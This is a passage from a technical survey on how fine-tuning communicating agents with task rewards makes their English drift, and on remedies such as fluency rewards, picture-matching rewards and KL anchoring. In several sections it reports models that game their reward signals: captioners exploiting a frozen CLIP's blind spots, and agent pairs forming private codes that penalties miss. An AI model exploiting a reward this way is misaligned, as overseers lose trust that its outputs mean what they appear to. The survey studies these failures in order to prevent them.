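The symmetry explains why nothing pulls a drifted pair back to English, but not why a pair that starts with English would leave it. In the two-button game, English is as stable as the swapped code, and a pair in which both agents start above ½ always ends up speaking English perfectly.

*On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler, 2026) gives more general results that support this. It covers signalling games with equal numbers of situations, signals and actions. The paper proves that an arrangement in which each situation has its own signal is stable under learning exactly when it is strict, meaning that if either agent alone changed any of its choices, it would do worse. Two standard learning methods then return to the arrangement from any sufficiently close starting point. In the paper's simulations, four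 learning algorithms, including the widely used reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, also converged reliably in games with several such arrangements.

Sullivan and Koller also distinguish between allowing drift and causing it, in their case for language models that reason in writing. They prove that a reward for correct answers alone sets no upper limit on drift. Their proof mixes the original model with one that always writes the least human-like reasoning and then the best answer. As the share of the second model grows, the expected reward never falls below its starting value, while the distance from human language goes to infinity. Drift does have a finite limit under imitation training on a fixed set of examples. But they add that the reward allows drift and "does not in itself *cause* language drift to occur."

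One cause is imperfect pretraining. Lu and colleagues' agents began self-play with task and language scores of about 65%, with many words still badly learned. An average of 65% can include words that the sender gets wrong more often than right, and self-play may reinforce the wrong meanings of those words. Jacob and colleagues add that a receiver trained on human examples is only as good as those examples, which may be poor play. The reward can push both agents away from them.

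Chance is another cause. A policy gradient learns from randomly drawn messages, so a lucky draw can make a wording more common. The sender in the earlier example writes "two balls" nine times in ten and "ball ball" once, and the receiver acts correctly on both. When a success beats the baseline, the update pushes up the message that was sent, and the push is stronger for rarer messages. It is 0.1 for "two balls" and 0.9 for "ball ball", measured on the raw score from which the network computes its probabilities. Over many rounds the pushes balance, because "two balls" is sent nine times as often. But a batch of ten contains exactly one "ball ball" only 39% of the time. If it contains two, the pushes add up to 1.8 against 0.8, and "ball ball" becomes more common. In later batches the pushes balance on average at the new probability, so nothing restores the old one and the sender's wording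 drifts at random.

This also shows why the stability result of Sahitaj and colleagues protects English less than it seems to. English has many ways to say the same thing, so a sender loses nothing by switching between them, and the arrangement is not strict. Switching is harmless at first, but once the sender stops using a word, the receiver gets no more practice with it, and updates for other words can change how the receiver responds to it. Similarly, in game theory, the rules of probability do not determine what a receiver should believe on seeing a signal that is never sent. When the sender later tries the word again, it may work for a different meaning. This could explain cases like "punk" for "child", though Lee and colleagues' results show only that the change happened.

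The partner is moving as well, and Lazaridou and colleagues note that self-play produces pair-specific habits in tasks without language too. Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, make the point mathematically for a game in which the receiver has to reconstruct an object *X* from the message *M*. They split the loss, the quantity that training reduces, into two parts:

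$$\mathcal{L} = H(X \mid M) + \mathbb{E}_{m}\left[D_{KL}\big(\rho^{*}(\cdot \mid m)\,\|\,\rho(\cdot \mid m)\big)\right]$$

The first part measures how much doubt about the object remains for someone who knows exactly how the sender uses its messages. The second is the distance between that ideal reading, ρ\*, and the receiver's actual reading, ρ. Relabelling the messages changes neither part. But while the receiver's reading is not ideal, the second part pushes the sender towards messages that this receiver already handles well, and the receiver meanwhile adjusts to the sender. If the receiver misreads an English word, the loss falls equally whether the receiver learns the English meaning or the sender adopts the mistake.

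Finally, a task reward usually doesn't penalize bad style. Little words such as "a" and "is" rarely change what the receiver does, so a sender that drops them loses little or no reward. Repetition isn't penalized either, which fits the repeated tokens in Lee and colleagues' translation game. It could even help if it made the receiver more confident about the word that matters. Rita and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents that started without language developed "anti-efficient" codes with needlessly long messages, as one would expect when length isn't penalized.

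### What sets the direction

In the two-button game, which code wins depends only on the starting values. In richer tasks, the reward can favour a particular wrong meaning. Jacob and colleagues give an example from MiniRTS, a strategy game in which a sender gives orders in English and a receiver controls an army. Both agents first learned from 76,045 human instructions and the actions that followed them. The sender could choose only among the 500 most common instructions, so its grammar could not decay. The researchers then rewarded the agents only for winning, and their win rate against computer opponents rose from 30.3% to 65.7%.

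Some words, including "swordman", changed meaning more than others in this training. Jacob and colleagues suggest that "swordman" did so because the spearman is a slightly stronger unit overall. A receiver that builds a spearman when told to build a swordman gets a better army by accident, and the reward reinforces the mistake.

If the sender orders too many swordmen, the sender can start asking for spearmen, or the receiver can build spearmen when told to build swordmen. Either change wins more games, but only the first preserves the English meanings. This goes beyond the relabelling symmetry because, as long as the sender keeps giving the same orders, misreading them gets more reward than reading them correctly. This explanation is a hypothesis. The researchers trained agents on variants of the game with different unit strengths, but didn't test it by comparing which words shifted in each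 variant.

### Limits of the two-button model

The model can only represent drift in which the two messages swap meanings. Each agent has one parameter, so a sender that is right 30% of the time about triangles is also right 30% of the time about squares. As Jacob and colleagues acknowledge, this assumes that different messages should lead to different actions. The model cannot represent a sender that always writes "push red" or a receiver that always pushes blue.

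With more freedom, pairs can also end up with codes that lose distinctions. Skyrms reports in *Signals* that when all situations are equally likely, evolution does not settle on codes in which the sender ignores the situation and the receiver ignores the signal, because those codes are unstable. He calls unequal probabilities "bad news" for this result. Huttegger (2007), in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, finds that partial communication can evolve with positive probability in some games. Real situations are rarely equally likely, so a drifting pair may merge two meanings in one word as well as swap them. Lu and colleagues saw such merging in agents that started without a language and used the same word for several property values.

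For a receiver above ½ to drift in the model, the sender must also start below ½, which means naming the wrong button more often than the right one. Agents with reasonable English should mostly start above that level, and the model then predicts that training will improve their English. Yet Lu and colleagues saw a sender replace a word that it had mostly used correctly. The model can't produce that kind of drift because it has no random draws, synonyms or large steps that could move a pair from improving to drifting.

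The model adjusts probabilities directly, whereas real networks adjust raw scores and compute probabilities from them. Real networks therefore learn more slowly when a probability is near 0 or 1. This simplification does not matter much, because the slowdown affects both agents alike and the border stays where their probabilities sum to 1.

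## Do rewards for fluency and for matching a picture keep the English intact?

A task reward gives English and every relabelled copy of English the same score. One remedy is to add a second reward that English earns and the copies don't. Lee and colleagues tested a fluency reward, which a language model computes, and a reward for matching a picture. They used a translation game that Lu and colleagues later reused to study seeded iterated learning.

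### The translation game

The sender reads a French sentence and translates it into English. The receiver sees only the English and translates it into German. Suppose the French is "un enfant assis sur un rocher", a caption for a picture of a child sitting on a rock. The sender draws an English message one token at a time. The receiver then assigns a probability to the German sentence that a person wrote for the same picture, and the logarithm of that probability is the sender's reward:

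$$R = \log p_B(d \mid m)$$

Here *m* is the English message, *d* the human German sentence and *p*_B the receiver's probability. The reward is 0 when the receiver is certain of the right German and falls as the receiver becomes less certain. REINFORCE uses this reward to make the message more or less probable. Meanwhile, ordinary supervised training raises the probability the receiver gives to *d* after *m*. The receiver therefore learns to translate whatever the sender writes, even if it is no longer English.

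The game suits the study of drift because the right message is known. The fine-tuning data come from Multi30k, a set of 30,000 pictures with captions in English, French and German. Every French caption therefore has a human-written English sentence with the same meaning. The task reward never uses this sentence, and it serves as the reference for the English BLEU score. In a negotiation, there is no known right sentence to compare an agent's message with. The measurement shares BLEU's limitations, though, and each caption has only one English reference.

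Both agents first learned to translate by training on IWSLT, a collection of translated TED talks. On talks, the sender scored 34.05 BLEU and the receiver 21.94. On captions, the sender's English scored 27.18 and the pair's German 16.30. Lu and colleagues call the talks task-agnostic data and the captions task-related data. Because the subject matter changes, both agents still have something to learn in the game, such as the vocabulary of captions.

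Lee and colleagues cap each English message at the length of its French source, which keeps padding from affecting the BLEU scores. The cap also hides one kind of drift, because without it the messages grew excessively long.

### What the task reward did to the English

Training on the task reward alone raised the German score from 16.30 to 24.51 and lowered the English score from 27.18 to 12.38. Much of the German gain did not require drift. When the researchers froze the sender and trained only the receiver, the German score rose to 22.37 and the English stayed the same. Training the sender as well raised the German score by only another 2.14 points and lowered the English score by 14.8.

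The messages became repetitive. For "an old man wearing a black jacket is looking on the table", the sender wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table", then repeated "table" up to the length limit. The receiver's German output described an older man looking at the table, even though the English message had no word for "man", but it put him in a black shirt instead of a jacket.

On the captions, the pretrained sender used 12.0 different tokens per message, and 87% of its tokens were not repeats. After training on the task reward, these figures fell to 9.2 and 65%. Over the whole development set, however, its vocabulary grew from 2,867 to 3,197 different tokens. It used the most common English words less and rare ones more, which made its word distribution flatter. Lee and colleagues suggest that common words are less useful for telling sentences apart, which would give the sender little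 reason to keep them.

Another possible cause is the entropy bonus that Lee and colleagues added to the training objective to encourage exploration. It rewards the sender for spreading its probability over many words, whatever the task. They report no run without the bonus. It cannot fully explain the drift, since Lu and colleagues saw the English decline in the same game with the Gumbel method.

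The drift affected function words most. On the talks, the researchers counted how often the sender produced a word of a given type when the human English contained it. The sender trained on the task reward produced 22% of the instances of "to", 36% of the full stops and 57% of determiners such as "the". A sender that also had a fluency reward produced 55%, 84% and 72%. The two senders produced almost the same share of nouns, at 38% and 39%. The comparison omits the pretrained sender, so it doesn't show how much English each sender lost during fine-tuning.

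Some content words took on meanings private to the agents. The sender that used "punk" for "child" in 15 of 35 sentences also wrote "a punk sits sitting sitting next next a airline" about a toddler eating a snack at a table. The German translation described a child sitting at a table and reading a book, with no mention of the snack.

### The two added rewards

For the fluency reward, Lee and colleagues trained a separate language model on English text and added the logarithm of the probability it gives the whole message:

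$$R^{LM} = \log p_B(d \mid m) + \beta_{LM} \log p_{LM}(m)$$

For the picture reward, they used a network called VSE++, which had learned to match photographs with their captions. This term is higher the better the message picks out the picture *i* that the French caption describes:

$$R^{G} = \log p_B(d \mid m) + \beta_{G} \log p_{G}(i \mid m)$$

The weights β set how much each added reward counts relative to the task. A third version of the training used both rewards. The language model and the matching network stayed fixed during the game, so they could not adapt to a new code from the sender as the receiver could.

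The researchers trained the language model on four bodies of text: Wikipedia articles (WikiText), two sets of picture captions (MS COCO and Flickr30k), and all three combined. The table gives the average BLEU over three runs.

| Text behind the fluency reward | English, no picture reward | English, with picture reward | German, no picture reward | German, with picture reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
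| No fluency reward | 12.38 | 14.20 | 24.51 | 26.23 |
| WikiText | 21.63 | 23.65 | 26.88 | 27.87 |
| MS COCO captions | 25.05 | 26.24 | 27.66 | 27.86 |
| Flickr30k captions | 24.85 | 25.99 | 27.60 | 27.82 |
| All three | 23.60 | 24.75 | 27.67 | 28.08 |

Most of the recovery in English came from the fluency reward. With WikiText, it recovered 9 of the 15 lost points, and with captions, more than 12. Adding the picture reward raised each score by between one and two points. The best score was less than a point below the pretrained sender's 27.18.

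The kind of text used to train the language model mattered more than the amount. A model trained on all three collections preserved the sender's English less well than one trained on captions alone, probably because captions resemble the messages the sender has to write. The sender had learned its English from talks, so the higher scores for caption models may reflect a newly learned caption style as well as better preserved English.

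Every system with an added reward translated into German better than the one trained on the task reward alone. The best came within three points of a model of the same size that translated French captions directly into German (30.73). Lee and colleagues propose that the fluency and picture rewards, though they can only rule codes out, help by narrowing the sender's search to messages that are already useful. The sender has to find a good code by trial and error. With a vocabulary of about 20,000 tokens, a 14-token message can take roughly 10⁶⁰ forms, and REINFORCE learns only from the ones the sender tries.

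The evidence is weaker for the picture reward than for the fluency reward. Lee and colleagues report that the picture reward had a statistically significant effect on the English with every language model, but they tested sentences from only one run of each system, the one with the median German score. The test therefore accounts for variation between sentences but not between runs. Judged by the spread over the three runs, each gain is only one to two standard errors. However, all five comparisons in the table favour the picture reward, so the effect is probably real but small.

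### Why fluent messages can be false

The fluency term depends on the message but not on the French sentence or the picture, so it is the same for a true message and an equally probable false one. "A man in a red jacket" and "a man in a blue jacket" are about equally probable English, so a pair of agents that swapped the two colours would lose almost no reward. The term does discourage swaps that make a sentence unusual. "A punk sitting on a rock" is less probable than "a child sitting on a rock", and Lee and colleagues saw fewer such swaps with the fluency reward, but still some. They found none when the sender also had the picture reward.

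The two terms together do not guarantee that the English keeps its meaning, because the receiver is also training. With β equal to 1, they add up to the logarithm of *p*_B(*d* | *m*) · *p*_LM(*m*). By Bayes' rule, the message that maximises this product is the English sentence most likely to be the original of the German one, provided that *p*_LM reflects what English speakers write and *p*_B reflects how people would translate English into German. But *p*_B only reflects how this receiver has learned to read this sender. If the receiver learned to translate "democracy is a political system" into the German for two elephants and a lion, that message would earn a high reward for both success and fluency.

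The WikiText language model scored messages from training with the fluency reward alone as slightly more fluent than those from training with both the fluency and picture-matching rewards. But the fluency-only messages were further from the human English, and they had gained their extra fluency by losing some of their meaning.

The fluency reward also favours common words. The log probability of a message is a sum over its words, so each word lowers it, and a rare word lowers it more. If the language model gives "black" a probability of 1 in 50 before "jacket", including the word lowers the message's log probability by 3.9. If naming the colour raises the receiver's probability for the right German adjective from 0.1 to 0.8, the log of that probability rises by 2.1. With a weight β of 1 on the fluency reward, the sender therefore gets a higher total reward by leaving "black" out. Including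 the word raises the total only if β is below about 0.53, ignoring any effect on the other words.

The numbers above are invented, but the results fit the pattern. For the man in the black jacket, the sender with the fluency reward wrote "a old man in a jacket looking on the table", and the German translation also left out the colour. On the talks, this sender produced 21% of the adjectives in the human English, compared with 32% for the sender with only the task reward. Its vocabulary on the captions shrank to 2,438 tokens. It also kept adding quotation marks after the full stop, because these are common in the text used to train many language models, though rare in Multi30k.

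A receiver that has learned what captions usually contain can guess some of what the message leaves out, so the task reward does not fully penalize such omissions. When the sender shortened a caption about an American football player to "a player of white and red talking to a coach", the receiver's German still mentioned a football player, though of the wrong kind ("fußballspieler", a soccer player).

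Lee and colleagues also tried giving the fluency reward after every word instead of once per message. The results were worse, and they suspect that the frequent fluency rewards outweighed the single reward for the translation.

### Why pictures alone barely help

The picture reward favors words with the right meaning, which the fluency reward does not, since a photograph of a red jacket matches "red" better than "blue". Yet on its own it raised the English BLEU score only from 12.38 to 14.20. A matching network learns to tell the right caption from other captions, all written by people. It isn't trained to penalize bad grammar, and a list of the right nouns may match a picture as well as a sentence does. BLEU, as Lee and colleagues point out, mostly measures surface form, so it may also miss some improvement in meaning.

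Later work on image captioning shows the same weakness with a much stronger matching network, CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on 400 million pairs of images and texts. In *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022), a captioning model learned first from human captions and then from a reward based on CLIP's score for how well its caption fit the picture. BLEU fell from 32.5 to 6.2, but the share of captions for which a CLIP model ranked the right picture first rose from 21.8% to 42.5%, above the 29.5% for human captions. One caption about parked aeroplanes ended with "outside a terminal window motion position area motionn".

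CLIP stayed frozen in this experiment, so the garbling came from the captioning model learning to exploit what CLIP ignores, not from two agents adapting to each other. In *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model*, Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues (2024) describe CLIP as working much like a bag of words, linking objects in the picture to words but taking little account of word order. They counted about 11.8 repeated words per caption after training with CLIP's score, compared with 1.5 before.

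Both projects repaired part of the damage by training the scoring network to recognize grammatical text. The 2022 project added a small classifier to CLIP and trained it to distinguish human captions from copies with repeated, missing or shuffled words. The reward was a weighted sum of the picture score and the probability that the caption was grammatical. BLEU recovered to 16.9, and retrieval fell only to 35.8%. Human judges preferred these captions in 49.0% of comparisons with the original captioning model's, and preferred the original's in 41.8%. The grammar score has an advantage over Lee and colleagues' fluency reward because it cannot exceed 1, so once a caption is clearly grammatical, the sender gains almost nothing by choosing more common words.

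Moratelli and colleagues instead retrained CLIP on the faulty captions that the earlier CLIP rewards had produced. Repetition dropped from 11.8 words per caption to 2.7, and BLEU rose from 14.3 to 20.8, still well below the 32.8 that the model scored without any reward. Some of that gap may be harmless, since true details that the human captions omit do not raise BLEU.

Rewarding captions for matching a picture does not always damage their grammar. Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, trained captioning models to write descriptions from which a frozen CLIP could pick the right picture out of 100. They used REINFORCE with no fluency reward and no human captions, and reported no problems with repetition or grammar. On one dataset, Conceptual Captions, BLEU fell from 7.32 to 3.92. But people trying to find the right picture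 among ten similar ones succeeded 47.6% of the time with the finetuned models' captions, compared with 36.2% with captions from before finetuning and 42.8% with human captions.

The human captions in this dataset are texts that websites attached to their images, and many make little sense away from those websites. One is "digital art selected for the #", where the trained model wrote "a boy in a pond with a lot of stars". Here the model became less similar to its human examples and easier for people to understand. A drop in similarity to human text therefore doesn't prove that training damaged the model's English, at least when the human text describes the image poorly.

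Dessì and colleagues credit the fluency of the models they started from. That cannot be the full explanation, because the captioning model in the 2022 project had also learned from human captions before the reward made it repeat itself. Dessì and colleagues built their main captioning model on GPT-2, which had learned from far more text than captions, and fine-tuned it with a much smaller learning rate, 10⁻⁷ against Lee and colleagues' initial 10⁻³. Either difference could matter, but no experiment separates them. The captions did move further from the human ones when Dessì and colleagues made the task harder by including ten distractors that closely resembled the target. BLEU on COCO fell from 32.31 to 29.20, and they suspect that the model was fitting quirks of the frozen CLIP.

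A single score still overlooks things when models are larger. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) reports that one overall reward for a caption degrades captioning ability, and proposes comparing captions claim by claim with the image. Even then, the designer has to choose between a reward that favors captions that omit few facts and one that favors captions that invent few. According to *Re³Cap* (2026), reinforcement learning methods for captioning still lag behind supervised fine-tuning.

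### How far the translation result carries

Lee and colleagues' results come from a favourable setting, because captions are short and name visible things. A picture offers little help with a sentence like "I would like to cancel my booking". Grounding also helped somewhat on the talks, where the sender with both rewards produced 33% of the adjectives and 26% of the verbs in the human English, compared with 21% and 18% with the fluency reward alone. But these shares are low for any translator, and the sender had already learned to translate talks in pretraining.

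The picture reward also needs a photograph for every training sentence and a network already trained to match such photographs with English. Multi30k takes its English captions from Flickr30k, the collection on which Lee and colleagues trained their matching network, so the network scored the same kind of sentence it was trained on. An application without a large set of captioned pictures would have a less accurate matching network.

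The agents were small recurrent networks with 256 hidden units, and the receiver's German was poor before the game. A stronger pretrained model might need less protection against drift, or might get around the rewards in subtler ways. The researchers did not test the messages on human readers, so they could have missed pragmatic drift. Even with both rewards, the sender used a vocabulary 11% smaller than the pretrained sender's on the captions, which suggests that its English had narrowed.

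### Larger pretrained models

Steinert-Threlkeld, Zhou and colleagues, in *Emergent Communication Fine-tuning (EC-FT) for Pretrained Language Models*, proposed communication games as a general way to fine-tune models that have learned only from text. Downey, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to translate by learning to communicate*, applied this idea to mBART, a large network that had learned to restore damaged text in 25 languages. They aimed to translate between English and Chinese, German, Nepali or Sinhala without any human-translated sentences. They treated drift as a hazard to contain, whereas Lee and colleagues made it their object of study.

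In their game, mBART's decoder is the sender and its encoder the receiver. The sender describes a picture in one of the two languages, and the receiver has to pick that picture out of 16. In one version the sender sees the picture itself, and in the other it reads an English caption of it. The game is meant to tie descriptions in both languages to the same pictures and so to each other.

Several measures kept the text in the intended language. Before the game, the sender was trained on English captions written by people. During the game, a marker at the start of each message indicated which language to use, and a filter allowed only the tokens that make up 99% of ordinary text in that language. The sender could not repeat any run of four tokens within a message. A KL penalty kept its word probabilities near those of a frozen language model. The game also lasted only 2,048 training steps.

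The filter and the ban on repetition prevent some structural drift, such as switching to another script or writing "table" ten times, but not drift in meaning, since a Nepali word for the wrong thing passes both. Only the receiver's choice among pictures could correct such errors, and the receiver was also being trained.

After the game, the model trained on back-translation for at least 6,144 steps, translating real sentences into the other language and learning to recover the originals. Downey and colleagues compared the result with back-translation alone. The version with captions scored higher for all four languages, but only slightly for three: 15.58 BLEU against 14.90 for Chinese, 22.42 against 22.39 for German and 3.02 against 2.95 for Sinhala. Nepali rose 15%, from 3.60 to 4.14, but both scores are too low for usable translation.

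These are the best of three runs each. Of the 12 runs with captions, four collapsed to a BLEU of 0.10 or less, while none of the 12 runs without the game did. For Nepali, two of the three collapsed, so the gain comes from one run, and the average over all three falls from 3.44 to 1.42. The version with pictures instead of captions collapsed in every Sinhala run. Drift could be the cause, because back-translation would work poorly with a model that had lost its Nepali or Sinhala during the game. The published results can't confirm this, since Downey and colleagues scored only the final translations, not the messages in the game. They also did not remove the protective measures one at a time, so the contribution of each is unknown.

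The newer *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues, 2025) uses a larger model and a different safeguard. The 12-billion-parameter model Gemma-3 repeatedly described one of four pictures to a simulated listener, with the earlier rounds in view. Each time, it wrote four descriptions, and training taught it to prefer the shortest one that had worked to any that were longer or had failed. Vaduguru and colleagues chose these comparisons over a weighted sum of rewards because, citing Lee and colleagues, they note that some weighted sums are difficult to optimise. Only the sender learned, and the comparisons used only descriptions it had written, which should keep the preferred messages close to its pretrained English.

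With human listeners, the messages for photographs became 41% shorter over a game, while the listeners' success rose by 16%. When training rewarded success alone, messages grew 7% longer. The shorter messages left out words the listener no longer needed, as people do when they talk about the same thing repeatedly. But the listeners saw the right answer after every guess, so their success reflects names they had learned during the game as well as plain English.

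## Does a penalty for leaving the pretrained model keep the English intact?

Lee and colleagues' fluency and picture rewards come from separate networks, neither of which takes the French sentence the sender translates as input. The pretrained sender does, and its English is usable from the start. Developers can therefore freeze a copy of the sender before the game and subtract a penalty from the reward when the trained sender's word probabilities differ from the copy's. This method is called KL anchoring, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence that measures the difference, and the frozen copy is the anchor.

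### What the penalty measures

For a given input *o*, let π be the sender in training and π₀ the anchor. The divergence is an average over the messages the sender now writes:

$$D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_m \pi(m \mid o)\,\log\frac{\pi(m \mid o)}{\pi_0(m \mid o)}$$

Suppose for a picture of a child, the anchor writes "child" with probability 0.99 and "punk" with probability 0.01. A sender with the same probabilities has a divergence of zero. A sender that always writes "punk" has a divergence of log(1/0.01), about 4.6, and one that always writes "child" has a divergence of log(1/0.99), about 0.01. In a longer message, the log ratios of the words add up.

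Sullivan and Koller's definition of drift puts the human distribution first, so it averages over what people would write. The penalty averages over what the sender writes, so it penalizes lost vocabulary only lightly. If the anchor uses a certain wording 10% of the time and the sender drops it completely, the divergence is only log(1/0.9), about 0.1, while in the other direction it would be infinite. The penalty is therefore much better at keeping out strange messages than at preserving the sender's range of expression.

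### How much drift the reward can buy

With the penalty, the sender maximises the expected reward minus β times the divergence:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \pi}[R(m)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The weight β sets the strength of the anchor. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the distribution that maximises this objective:

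$$\pi^*(m) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(m)\,e^{R(m)/\beta}$$

*Z* is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best the sender can do, take the logarithm of both sides and solve for the reward:

$$R(m) = \beta\log\pi^*(m) - \beta\log\pi_0(m) + \beta\log Z$$

Putting this into *J* cancels the terms with π₀ and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

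The sender can't change *Z*, and a divergence is never negative, so *J* is highest when π equals π\*. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the prior belief about what to write and the exponential of the reward as the evidence that updates it. Their proof assumes β = 1, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the proof for any β.

In an invented example, the receiver now reliably translates "punk" as the German word for "child" but is unsure how to translate "child" itself. The sender therefore gets a reward of 1 for "punk" and 0.5 for "child". The sender's odds of choosing "punk" over "child" are the pretrained odds, 1 to 99, multiplied by e^(0.5/β).

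| β | Factor on the odds | Probability of "punk" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 60% |
| 0.05 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

The two words are equally likely at β ≈ 0.11. Below that the sender mostly writes "punk", and no positive β rules the word out, because with a large enough reward the exponential can outweigh any pretrained probability above zero. Korbak and colleagues note that the sender almost always gives up some reward in return for less drift, and Sullivan and Koller prove more generally that limiting drift also limits the expected reward.

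Each further gain in reward also takes more divergence as the sender moves away from the pretrained model. For small departures, the formula makes the gain in reward proportional to 1/β and the divergence proportional to 1/β², so doubling the gain takes four times the divergence. Korbak and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with human feedback, by Bai and colleagues, in which reward grew with the square root of the divergence throughout training. They think the Bayesian account has yet to explain this regularity. The small-departure result matches it near the start of training but doesn't account for the rest.

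The anchor does determine how often the sender uses each of two wordings that earn the same reward. If the receiver understands "punk" and "child" equally well, the exponential factor is 1, and the best sender writes "punk" 1% of the time, as before training. Any positive β has this effect, whereas the task reward alone does not restore a wording the sender has lost by chance.

The penalty is less dependable once the receiver has drifted from English. Suppose that in the two-button game the anchor names the right button 99% of the time, but the receiver has learned to push whichever button isn't named. The sender now earns 1 for naming the wrong button and 0 for naming the right one. With β at 0.5, the best sender still names the right button 93% of the time, so the receiver has reason to relearn English. With β at 0.1, the best sender names the right button only 0.4% of the time, and the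 swapped code survives. The best sender favors the right button when β is above about 0.22.

Without any penalty, the best sender puts all its probability on the messages with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and cite earlier work that found its symptoms, less fluent and more repetitive text, in translation, summarisation, dialogue and other tasks. They argue that even a perfect reward would lead to it, because the objective places no value on variety. They think variety matters even in translation, where a single best output might seem enough, because a full range of outputs also shows how uncertain the model is, and its most probable output is often poor. Collapse is different from drift, since a sender that always writes the same good English caption for a picture has collapsed without drifting.

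### An anchor with the input and an anchor without it

Penalising divergence from a prior comes from control theory, where it is called KL control. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied it to fine-tuning networks that generate sequences. They trained a network on melodies, froze a copy, then rewarded the original for following rules of music theory while penalising divergence from the copy. The copy supplied what the rules left out, since music theory can't fully specify a good tune. Listeners found the resulting melodies more pleasing than those from the network without the reward. In a second test, on text strings that encode molecules, the method produced more valid molecules.

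*Sequence Tutor* also splits the penalty into two rewards, one for choices that are likely under the prior and one for keeping choices varied. With only the first, the best policy always makes the same choice. Lee and colleagues' fluency reward is the first, computed with a general language model, and their entropy bonus is a version of the second with its own weight.

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) applied the method to conversation. They collected people's chats with more than 40 dialogue models and trained on this fixed dataset, rewarding signs that the person was enjoying the chat, such as positive sentiment and longer conversations. The prior was a pretrained dialogue model with a vocabulary of 20,000 words. People who then talked to the trained models rated the method above earlier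 methods for learning from fixed datasets. But no partner was learning alongside the model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a KL penalty prevents co-adaptation.

Havrylov and Titov (2017) were the first to use such a penalty in a communication game, in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*. Their agents began with no language. A sender described a photograph in up to 14 symbols, and a receiver had to pick it out from 127 others. To make the messages more like English, Havrylov and Titov penalised divergence from a language model trained on image captions. The language model had no access to the photographs, so the penalty measured only how closely a message resembled a caption. They call this a "weak form of grounding" and warn that "red" might come to refer to blue.

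The penalty cut the pair's success from 95.65% to 52.51%. A receiver trained on human captions scored 52.51% as well, identical to the second decimal place, although the paper describes the two results only as similar. One reading is that the agents lost exactly the advantage that a private code has over captions. The mathematics suggests another cause. Averaged over photographs *t*, the penalty towards a model that doesn't see them splits into two parts:

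$$\mathbb{E}_t\, D_{KL}\big(q(m \mid t)\,\|\,p(m)\big) = I(t;m) + D_{KL}\big(q(m)\,\|\,p(m)\big)$$

Here *q* is the sender and *p* is the language model. The last term is the distance of the messages as a whole from English captions. The other term, *I*(*t*; *m*), is the amount of information a message carries about its photograph, so a penalty based on a general language model also penalises the sender for communicating. Identifying one photograph among 128 with certainty takes seven bits, which adds 4.85 nats to the divergence even if every message is perfect English.

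An anchor that receives the same input as the sender does not penalise information that the pretrained sender would have conveyed anyway. It also penalises wrong words, which a fluency score misses. A pretrained translator given "un enfant" assigns "man" a very low probability, so the sender incurs a large penalty for writing "man" instead of "child". However, there is almost no penalty for repeating a mistake that the pretrained model often makes.

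Lu and colleagues place KL methods among the remedies that need an external labelled dataset and reward engineering for each task. That description fits Havrylov and Titov's version, which needed a separate set of captions. But penalizing a sender for moving away from its own pretrained version requires no data beyond the pretraining data, just memory for a second model and a choice of β.

### What the penalty leaves out

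Both kinds of anchor only compare the sender's probabilities with those of another model, so they treat a message the same whether the receiver understands it as a person would or has attached a private meaning to it.

Suppose a game has two pictures, four short captions are true of both, and the anchor gives all four equal probability. The sender could use two of them when the target is the darker picture and the other two when it is the lighter one. Every message would be fluent and true. This convention halves the number of captions the sender can choose from in each round, so its divergence from the anchor is log 2, about 0.69, and with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.07. If a win earns 1 and a loss −1, the convention raises the pair's average reward from 0, which they would get by guessing, to 1. Even at β = 1.44, where the penalty for always following the convention equals the gain, the best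 sender follows it in four messages out of five.

Raising β further weakens the convention and useful changes equally. A caption that wins by naming the one object that differs between the pictures earns the same reward as one that wins through a private signal, so the formula treats them identically if they are equally probable under the anchor.

### Anchoring and freezing in the picture game

Lazaridou and colleagues tested the penalty in their game with two pictures. They also tried freezing the captioning model and training a small new component to choose among its sentences. The table gives the results on the difficult pairs, with fluency again measured as the log probability of a message under a separate language model.

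| Sender | Success with joint listener | Success with people | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning model, no reward | 0.77 | 0.78 | −8.63 |
| Reward fine-tuning, no penalty | 0.82 | 0.62 | −442.00 |
| Reward fine-tuning, KL penalty | 0.79 | 0.69 | −11.75 |
| Reward plus captioning practice, weight 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.71 | −18.08 |
| Reward plus captioning practice, weight 1 | 0.90 | 0.69 | −10.68 |
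| Frozen captioner, product of experts | 0.92 | 0.81 | −10.18 |
| Frozen captioner, product of experts with captioner's probability | 0.91 | 0.78 | −8.95 |
| Frozen captioner, noisy channel | 0.83 | 0.86 | −10.02 |

The KL penalty repaired the grammar. The sender now wrote "mike is sitting on the tent" instead of "it is camping camping", though the new sentence didn't match the picture. Reward fine-tuning had lowered the sender's success with people by 16 points, and the penalty recovered 7 of them. The sender trained with the penalty still did worse with people than the captioning model it started from, and only two points better with its own partner.

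The nine-point gap to the captioning model calls for some caution because human judges rated the two in different sessions. The game also includes only one anchored sender, so it doesn't show how success changes with β.

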